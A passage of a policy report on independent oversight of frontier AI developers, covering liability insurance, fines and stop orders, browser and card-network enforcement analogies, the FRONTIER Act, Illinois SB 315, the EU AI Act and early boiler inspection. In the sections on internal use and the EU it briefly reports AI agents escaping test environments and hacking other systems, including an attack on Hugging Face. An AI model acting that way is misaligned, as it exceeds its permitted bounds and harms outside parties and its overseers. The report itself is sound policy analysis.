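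Supervising auditors has political support. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry.

### Making the checker pay for its mistakes

An AI Frontiers essay proposes, as an alternative to IVOs, that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money.

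Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured losses, and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. Their expected annual losses are $20 million and $5 million. An insurer that charged the careless developer the careful developer's premium would lose $15 million a year on average, while a lenient auditor would still collect its fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect closely, and the careless developer can save up to $15 million a year by improving its safety.

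Insurance's value as a check on developers depends on courts holding them responsible for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure. Proposals that reward certified developers with protection from lawsuits would therefore weaken this check.

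Insurers can also fail as overseers. They may underprice a risk to win customers, which brings back the competition in leniency seen in New York. They may also find it cheaper to help a client avoid liability than to make it safer. In an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of an AI insurance company argues for insurers as overseers but asks whether their checks could turn into box-ticking.

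The largest problem is the size of the worst losses. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster causes $100 billion in damage, the insurer bears 1% of the harm. It has no more reason to prevent that disaster than an equally likely $1 billion accident. Insurers also depend on their clients not all claiming at once, but thousands of businesses might do so if they rely on the same faulty model.

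Insurers also lack past losses from which to calculate prices, and they have already started adding AI exclusions to their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls for a federal database of AI incidents to fill this gap in the data. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and could do the same for severe AI risks. This could give a reasonable estimate of how much a particular disaster would cost. Insurers would still have to use judgement to estimate its probability, which is what should make a careful developer's premium lower than a careless one's.

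CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses the private market cannot absorb, modelled on the one for nuclear accidents. A backstop would protect victims, but it would also relieve insurers of the losses that give them the most reason to be strict. Trout (2024) would avoid this by having the government cover developers directly and charge each according to its risk. Officials would then have to judge those risks themselves.

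Investors could provide more capital through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators might require these bonds as a condition of a licence. The developer pays investors regular interest, and a separate legal entity holds the investors' money in safe assets. If a defined catastrophe happens, that money goes towards the losses instead of back to the investors. The price of the bonds would give the public a running estimate of the danger, though investors would need much better information about developers than they have now.

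In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier companies fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's accidents. Each company would help pay for its rivals' mistakes, so it would have a reason to want them to be careful. But the members would also share an interest in keeping standards cheap, especially where the harm would fall on outsiders and exceed what the mutual could pay.

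None of these arrangements can price the risk of human extinction. Trout points out that governments, like companies, could not pay for an existential disaster. Insurance is therefore best suited to serious but survivable accidents. No auditor can have enough money at stake to match the worst dangers, so its independence has to come from how it is appointed and who rechecks its work.

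## What makes a developer comply?

An honest audit changes a developer's behaviour only if a bad result has consequences for the developer. An enforcer could use fines, orders to stop work, lawsuits, insurance terms, government contracts, publicity, expulsion from an industry body or loss of access to customers. Each can fail if the gain from breaking a rule exceeds the penalty, or if the enforcer is reluctant to act.

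### Fines

A fine deters a breach if *qF* > *G*, where *q* is the chance that the developer has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the developer gains from the breach. If a checker catches one breach in three, the fine has to be more than three times the gain.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that had not reached the floor of the US House of Representatives by mid-September 2026, would set a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. It would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so one that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. The strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A $365 million fine is about 22% of an average year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and about 0.7% for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

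Reaching a new capability first could be worth far more. Suppose a developer gains $2 billion by breaking a testing rule for a year:

| Detection rate | Penalty must exceed | Separate year-long violations needed at $1 million a day each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | 6 |
| 50% | $4 billion | 11 |
| 33% | $6 billion | 17 |
| 10% | $20 billion | 55 |

Penalties for separate violations add up. A developer that withheld records from its independent verification organization (IVO), ignored the IVO's recommendations and never published the IVO's report could owe about $1.1 billion after a year. Adding penalties together helps deter a company from defying the whole system, but not from taking one valuable shortcut. A developer that skips a month of tests to launch before a rival might commit a single violation for 30 days and owe at most $30 million.

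Nobody knows the true value of *G*, and compliance depends on the developer's own estimate of it. If a company expects AGI to be worth trillions of dollars, no fine it could afford would deter it.

### Orders to stop

Unlike a fine, a stop order takes away the lead a developer gains by cutting corners. Suppose two equal developers each have a 50% chance of winning a race, and cutting corners raises one developer's chance to 75%. If a checker catches that developer with probability *q* and halts it until the race is over, its chance of winning falls to 0.75 × (1 − *q*). When *q* is above one third, that is less than the 50% it would have had without cutting corners.

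That threshold is the same whether the prize is worth $10 billion or $100 billion. But at the same one-third detection rate, a fine would have to exceed $7.5 billion for the smaller prize and $75 billion for the larger one.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years. The prison term matters because shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, and the executive who made the decision may not.

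However, the Secretary could issue an order only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that merely skipped an audit would face fines and perhaps a court injunction. The first order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. If a shortcut had put the developer six months ahead, it would still have most of that lead after a 45-day halt. An order issued after a breakthrough would do even less, because the researchers would remember how they achieved it.

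### Courts, insurers, customers and peers

Lawsuits make a developer pay for the harm it causes, so the cost grows with the damage. But lawsuits are slow, and victims have to prove that the developer is to blame. The developer also can't pay more than it has, so if a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, others bear at least nine tenths of the loss.

Lawmakers can instead offer protection from lawsuits as a reward for passing an audit. This attracts developers only if they have reason to fear being sued. Once protected, they have less reason to do more than the audit requires. The FRONTIER Act would protect the auditors by letting victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That might persuade more firms to become IVOs, but would also remove one reason for them to be thorough. Brundage and colleagues favour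 narrower protection that covers good-faith audits, depends on the auditor following best practice and avoids a gap in liability.

Insurers can reward careful developers with lower premiums, but a rich developer may go without cover unless someone requires it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. They also want governments to make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence.

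Government purchasing has little effect on a developer that sells mostly to private customers. It can also fail to make a large supplier comply, because there are few frontier developers and a defence ministry may need the model more than the developer needs the contract.

Bad publicity can drive away a developer's customers, staff and investors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide bad findings from the government. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The redactions could cover trade secrets and the developer's methods of preventing risk, which may be the parts outsiders most need to judge. Customers may also stay with a developer whose model works well for them if the danger is mainly to other people.

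Fellow developers could expel a rule-breaker from their association. Peer pressure matters among nuclear operators, but an expelled AI developer would still have its models, data centres and customers. Its rivals might also want to punish it for reasons unrelated to safety.

### How browser makers police certificate authorities

Losing access to customers can be worse than a fine, because a company can pay a fine and keep selling. Governments often control this access, as the EU does for toys. Private bodies can also control it if they provide something companies need.

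When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. If browser makers stop trusting an authority, visitors to the websites it certified see security warnings. The websites then have to get certificates from another authority, and the distrusted one has little left to sell.

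In July 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue fraudulent certificates that could help attackers impersonate websites. DigiNotar detected the attack on 19 July, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. It cancelled some of the certificates but did not tell Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, even though some were for one of Mozilla's own websites.

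Mozilla first heard of a fraudulent DigiNotar certificate from Google. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) reports that DigiNotar eventually confirmed more than 200 fraudulent certificates, covering more than 20 domains. The intruder had issued others without leaving proper records, so nobody could tell how many existed. Mozilla had also received several reports of attackers using the certificates.

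Mozilla removed DigiNotar permanently. At the Dutch government's request, it at first exempted certificates for government services, but it dropped the exemption within days, after the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance that those certificates were safe. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt about three weeks after the removal. Its parent company had bought it for $12.9 million that January, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Forces DigiNotar Into Bankruptcy* (2011).

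Mozilla had been more lenient with Comodo, another authority, after hackers obtained nine fraudulent certificates through its Italian partners in March 2011. Comodo contained the problem and reported it immediately, so Mozilla blocked the certificates but continued to trust the company. This gave other authorities a reason to report their own mistakes. But Comodo was also a major supplier, and some readers of Mozilla's announcement asked why it had been treated so leniently.

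One reader complained that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to be trusted by Firefox, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. A private enforcer can act within days partly because it doesn't have to give the accused a trial, but the lack of a trial also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

Symantec was much harder to remove. It had bought its certificate business for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. By 2017 its certificates accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks, although busy websites count for more in that figure.

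In January 2017, Google began investigating 127 certificates that Symantec had failed to check properly, and the number grew to at least 30,000. Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without adequate supervision, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at these organisations. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that some of the organisations could issue the most trusted kind of certificate without the appropriate audits.

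Google decided against removing Symantec immediately. Websites would have had no time to choose a new supplier, and users would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them. If only one browser acted, users would also tend to blame the browser. In March, Google proposed gradually shortening the life of Symantec's certificates. By the end of July, after much debate, it had agreed on a different phased plan with others in the field, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out:

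- Certificates that Symantec's old system issued after 1 December 2017 would not be trusted.
- From April 2018, Google's Chrome browser would reject those issued before June 2016.
- From October 2018, Chrome would reject nearly all the rest.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* shows that Chrome carried out the plan, which it describes as a consensus among browser makers. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell the business to its competitor DigiCert for about $950 million and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares.

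Browser makers stopped trusting certificates from both DigiNotar and Symantec. The penalty ruined DigiNotar, but Symantec's size gave it 21 months and a profitable exit, though it still lost its place in the market. The threat was credible because websites could switch to other certificate authorities and the browser makers acted together. A frontier developer whose models ran inside hospitals and banks would be in a position closer to Symantec's than to DigiNotar's.

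In AI, the companies that supply computing power are the nearest equivalent to browser makers, because developers cannot train frontier models without it. But they would be awkward enforcers. Google, for example, rents out computing power and also builds frontier models, so it could gain from stopping a rival but would have little reason to stop itself.

### How card networks enforce a security standard

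Card networks such as Visa enforce security rules through a chain of contracts. Any business that accepts cards has to protect customers' card details according to the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) publishes the standard but leaves the penalties to the card networks.

Card networks can rely on banks to police shops. Visa makes each shop's bank responsible for the shop's compliance and can charge the bank if the shop breaks the rules, which gives the bank a reason to check. The bank then passes the charge on to the shop under their contract, as a lawyer explains in LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations* (2013). SecurityMetrics' *Visa PCI Enforcement Rules in 2015* warns that a bank may withhold money from a shop that keeps breaking the rules, or end its contract.

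The penalties increase with the seriousness of the case. According to Stripe's *PCI non-compliance fees*, a shop can owe a fee just for missing the deadline for a self-assessment questionnaire. If criminals steal card details while the shop is breaking the rules, the network can fine it $5,000 to $100,000. The shop may also have to pay for an investigation and replacement cards, and could lose the right to accept some types of card.

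Visa may waive its charge if investigators find no evidence that the shop was breaking the rules before or during the theft. This makes the standard worth following even for a shop that doubts it can prevent every theft.

The payment card system has weaknesses that AI certification could share. Its routine fees penalize missing paperwork, so a shop with good paperwork and poor security may pay nothing until card data is stolen. NetDiligence also describes a Visa rule that let the network recover losses only if a theft involved at least 15,000 Visa cards, so a theft of 14,999 cards would not have qualified even if it cost $10 million. A $100,000 penalty means little to a large retailer, which has more to fear from losing the ability to take cards.

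An AI regulator could hold cloud companies responsible for the developers they supply, as banks are held responsible for shops. This would work less well if a cloud company got most of its income from a few developers, because it might rather pay the penalty than lose one of them.

### Why the harshest penalties may go unused

A penalty deters developers only if they expect the regulator to impose it. Suppose a regulator can impose a $10 billion penalty but would dare to do so in only 1% of the cases it proves. The expected cost of a proven breach is then $100 million. A $500 million penalty that the regulator imposes in 80% of proven cases has an expected cost of $400 million.

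Regulators hesitate when a penalty would hurt bystanders. Shutting down a widely used model could disrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong. Removing Symantec overnight would similarly have disrupted the websites that used its certificates. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by letting the Secretary restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. Officials could, for example, block a model's tools for finding software flaws while leaving the rest of the service running.

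Very harsh penalties can also discourage honesty. If every reported mistake could close a company, its staff would have a strong reason to hide mistakes. And if small and large breaches bring the same penalty, a developer that has already committed a small one faces no further penalty for committing a large one.

Graduated sanctions start with a warning and become harsher if the developer does not respond. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, then issue a temporary order, and then a final one. If the danger were too imminent for a warning, the Secretary could skip it.

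Starting with warnings can take too long. A developer three months from a breakthrough could ignore two 45-day warnings and reach it before facing a stronger sanction. Enforcers therefore need to start with a stronger sanction if delay would let the developer keep its lead or cause irreversible harm.

### Internal use and published weights

Losing market access does not hurt a developer that does not plan to sell the model. It can use an unreleased model for its own research, and faster progress on the next model may be worth more than sales of the current one. An unreleased model can still cause harm, as OpenAI's research prototype did when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

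Fines and stop orders can apply to a developer's internal use of its models if the law covers that use. The FRONTIER Act does, and it would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But officials cannot stop the use of a model they don't know about, so enforcement depends on auditors who can look inside the company.

A regulator could also refuse to let a developer sell any model until the whole company passes an audit. A developer that broke rules in private would then risk losing its sales. The regulator would have less power over a developer that can survive for years on investors' money or on profits from other businesses.

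Published model weights are harder to control because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers without checking with the developer, so neither the developer nor a regulator can switch it off. A browser maker can withdraw trust because the browser checks a website's certificate when someone visits.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind someone who had downloaded the weights and was working independently. The order could cover modified versions of the model, but officials would have no practical way to find and delete every copy. Websites that host the weights could remove them, but that would only make new copies harder to get.

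Penalties after a model's weights are released can discourage the next developer, but they cannot undo the release. The bill would make developers publish their risk assessments by the time they release the weights, but would not generally require them to get permission first. A model that could help people build weapons has to be checked before release, when an order to stop can still work.

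## Which regimes for AI have been enacted or proposed, and how do they differ?

As of December 2026, outside checks on frontier developers are still largely voluntary. Illinois has passed the first American law to require annual audits, but the audits do not start until 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add checks by government-licensed third parties for the largest developers. The EU combines outside evaluations, which developers agree to arrange, with powers for its own officials. The White House has obtained promises from six companies.

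| Regime | Developers covered | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who chooses and pays the checker | After a failure | Status and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer, on topics the law lists | No outside audit required | Nobody | Fines of up to $1 million in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Enacted; in force since January 2026 in California, from January 2027 in New York |
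| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | The developer, on topics the law lists | A private auditor, every year; no licence needed | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer, above a federal minimum | A private auditor, every year; no licence needed | The developer | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
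| FRONTIER Act: independent verification organization (IVO) | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Congress sets the goal; government approves each IVO's methods | A licensed IVO, at least every six months | The developer hires a licensed IVO | Fines of up to $1 million a day; emergency orders for imminent danger | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | EU law, with detail in the code | Outside evaluators; the European Commission | The developer chooses evaluators; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | In force; Commission powers since August 2026 |
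| White House accord | The six signatories | Each company | An external auditor | The company | No penalty | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |

In every American scheme with an outside checker, the developer hires the checker, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. The schemes differ in what the checker has to judge and in what the government can do with the checker's conclusion.

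### Illinois adds an audit to California's model

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an outsider to confirm that developers comply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on developers' own documents with the independent verification Illinois now requires.

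The governor of Illinois signed the new law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Apart from the audit requirement, it differs little from the two earlier state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires each large developer to hire a competent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see whatever material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer can make the auditor read them on the developer's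 premises and restrict note-taking.

The auditor's report has to cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where and why it departed from it, and how well its internal controls work, including whether the managers responsible for the safety framework have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This is a conformity check, so a developer with a weak framework can still pass. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the developer sets the threshold.

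The ban on paying for a particular result stops a developer from offering an auditor a bonus for a clean report, but not from replacing an auditor who writes a critical one. Illinois does not license auditors or have anyone repeat their work. Its officials are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may not see the evidence behind a finding.

A critical report can lead to a fine only if the state's attorney general sues the developer for breaking its framework or another of its duties. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. The audit may still matter even though the fines are small, because customers, insurers and other regulators can read the published version.

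SB 315 gives employees a way to report problems an auditor might miss. Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. An engineer could use this channel to report an unrecorded test that the auditor never asked about.

The three laws closely match, which weakens the common complaint from companies that state rules are a patchwork. Levi and colleagues describe the law as adding to this "emerging patchwork". According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the laws' shared template as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois allows developers to follow federal rules instead, if those rules require equivalent audits and incident reports. The White House accord would probably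 not qualify, because its pledges are voluntary.

### Licensed verifiers in Connecticut and California

Connecticut has enacted a pilot for up to five IVOs, starting in July 2027. A small trial can show whether competent organisations will apply, and whether a state agency can tell good applicants from bad, before a larger system depends on them.

California considered a more ambitious bill, SB 813, which failed. As first introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. Supporters of such protection think it encourages developers to volunteer for checks, but developers would have received it before anyone knew whether certifiers could measure the risks.

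### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, produced the draft in June 2026, and it also covered education, employment and research. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

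The earlier draft would have had a licensed IVO check both whether a developer obeyed the rules and whether its precautions were adequate. The FRONTIER Act instead has an ordinary auditor check compliance and a licensed IVO judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate. The newer bill also leaves out the draft's section on whistleblowers.

Its duties grow with the size of the company. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model it releases and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A very large developer must do all of this and retain an IVO.

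Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor from Florida, defends the tiers as targeting only a handful of companies. They spare small companies the cost of an audit, but a company's size is an imperfect measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on a powerful model but earned nothing would fall into the lowest tier and need no audit, and SB 315 would not require one either. The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, although cheaper training methods could allow smaller companies to build dangerous models.

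The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to that of Illinois's SB 315. Both cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Both count attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill would also count help with making a cyber weapon, while SB 315 lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

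### What a licensed IVO would have to judge

An IVO has a harder task than a compliance auditor because it must decide whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still get a negative report.

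This definition does not cap the danger a model can pose. Suppose a model is expected to produce $500 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster costing $20 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, less than the benefits, so the model could pass. Ignoring benefits would be unreasonable, since that could block a model that prevents more deaths than it risks. But the people who gain from a model may not be the people it endangers, and the bill does not specify whose benefits count. Two IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one is more optimistic about its benefits.

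To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant the licence only after finding that the IVO is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore reject weak tests before anyone used them, a safeguard that SB 315 lacks.

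The IVO would then have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer would have 14 days to answer the recommendations in each report, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the answer was adequate. The bill would fine a developer that failed to answer. It would not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's regulations could.

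The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if:

- its plan was seriously misleading, or it departed from the plan in a way that damaged its work;
- it lost its independence from the AI industry;
- its methods became obsolete;
- it broke its duties under the law;
- a model it had verified proved to have inadequate protection.

An IVO could defend itself against the last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. The arrangement resembles the vigilant payment that Bova and colleagues recommend, because the IVO keeps its income by default and loses it if it misses a problem. An IVO with several clients could lose all of them by being too lenient with one.

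However, if only three IVOs held licences, revoking one could leave several of the largest developers without a verifier. Officials might therefore hesitate to revoke it, as browser makers hesitated to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

The bill partly addresses the problem of developers choosing their own IVOs. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, and the wording appears broad enough to let the Under Secretary assign it to a different IVO. This would resemble the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, except that the engineers there repeated a fixed share of readings, while the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any extra assessments.

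### From a warning to an order

If an IVO found that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it could not itself stop the model. For less urgent changes, such as a new ability that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report to the government and the developer.

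The Secretary could then choose to issue the kind of temporary stop order described earlier. A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to prove that the evidence supported the order.

No court could suspend a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The limit on early suspension would stop a developer from using a lawsuit to finish a dangerous project, but it could also let a mistaken order halt a safe model for weeks.

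The bill would also limit the government by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders and political pressure. But if Congress designed the procedure badly, officials would have no other way to restrict a model because of such a risk, though they could still restrict it for other reasons.

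### Replacing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing their own requirements that AI developers disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could keep general laws, rules for people who use AI, protections for children and conditions on their own purchases. Illinois could probably keep its whistleblower protection too, because it concerns disclosures by employees rather than those required of developers.

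Supporters of the bill want one set of national rules instead of many. The bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive reports and sue developers under the federal law. But states could no longer add requirements beyond the federal ones, the way Illinois added an audit to California's model.

The override could also leave a gap. The bill gives it no delayed start, so it would presumably apply at once, while developers would have a year or more to meet the main federal duties. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the timetable would look roughly like this:

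| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States lose the power to enforce their frontier AI rules |
| Late August 2027 | Deadline for federal rules on frameworks and IVO licences |
| 1 March 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| Late August 2028 | Deadline for very large developers to retain an IVO, if the first licence came a year earlier |
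| Early 2029 | First regular IVO reports due |

For the first year, no law would require a developer to keep the framework that California now makes it publish. Illinois's auditors would have started work two months before the federal deadline. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, a frontier developer, has offered Congress an alternative bill that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially, on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

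Without licences, the few organisations that can test frontier models could start sooner, because they would not have to wait for an agency to write rules and approve them. A hostile administration also could not shut out an evaluator by refusing it a licence. But under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that repeatedly missed dangers would lose its licence. Without licences, officials would need another way to remove it, and developers might prefer to keep hiring it.

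In an emergency, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first, with court review afterward. Requiring a court's approval guards against abuse, but a judge would have to decide a difficult technical question while the danger grew.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

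### The White House accord

President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models, did not sign.

The accord originally had no dates. Stan reports that the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force in December:

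| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in its own minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

The accord's main advantage is speed. It gives companies three months from signing to hire an auditor, while Illinois allows almost 18 months. Vice President Vance presented the accord as an example of how the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

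The timetable requires much less of the auditors than of the companies' recruiters. A company can meet the deadline for engaging an auditor by signing a contract on December 31, and the timetable sets no date for the auditor to finish. The auditor may also have no standards to audit against for the first month, because the company's minimum standards are not due until the end of January. The board committee's meeting is an aim rather than a requirement.

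A company that missed every deadline would face no penalty beyond bad publicity. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". That describes the enforcement fairly, but hiring outside auditors goes further than self-assessment. The value of these audits will depend on the contracts the companies negotiate, including how much the auditors can see and publish.

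### The European Union's regulator

The EU depends less on private auditors because its own officials can examine a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must test such a model, including by simulating attacks, and must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

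Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception reflects a real shortage of evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help end that shortage.

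Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts, so developers don't control who checks their models. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

The EU's fines can be much larger than those in Illinois. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could owe the EU up to €1.5 billion, while Illinois could seek at most $3 million for each repeat violation.

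The first big test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The outcome may depend on whether the AI Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts internal tests outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act avoid much of this uncertainty because both explicitly require large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally.

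## Where has third-party oversight made a dangerous industry safer?

None of the AI regimes has run long enough to show whether it prevents accidents, so the evidence has to come from older industries. Steam boilers, electrical goods and American nuclear power are three of the most promising. Nuclear power has the best measurements. The evidence on boilers is mostly historical, and the evidence on electrical goods shows how widely a safety mark was adopted rather than how many fires it prevented. In each industry a private body did much of the checking, but it needed insurers, the state or both to make companies comply.

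### Steam boilers

A boiler explodes when the pressure inside exceeds what its weakest part can bear. Corrosion, cracks and overheating weaken the boiler, and an inspector can often find this damage before it causes an explosion.

For decades few American owners inspected their boilers, although the Franklin Institute had published safety standards in 1836. In the 1850s a boiler exploded almost every four days, according to HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*, and in 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed more than 1,800 people. Most people dismissed such disasters as "acts of God", and factory owners expected to lose a worker or two when their boilers blew up.

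The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), founded in Connecticut on 30 June 1866, gave owners a reason to follow such advice. According to Carrier Management (2023), the company planned to study why boilers failed, set better standards, inspect boilers periodically, and offer insurance to encourage owners to accept the inspections. The insurance also gave HSB a reason to inspect thoroughly, because the company had to pay when an insured boiler failed.

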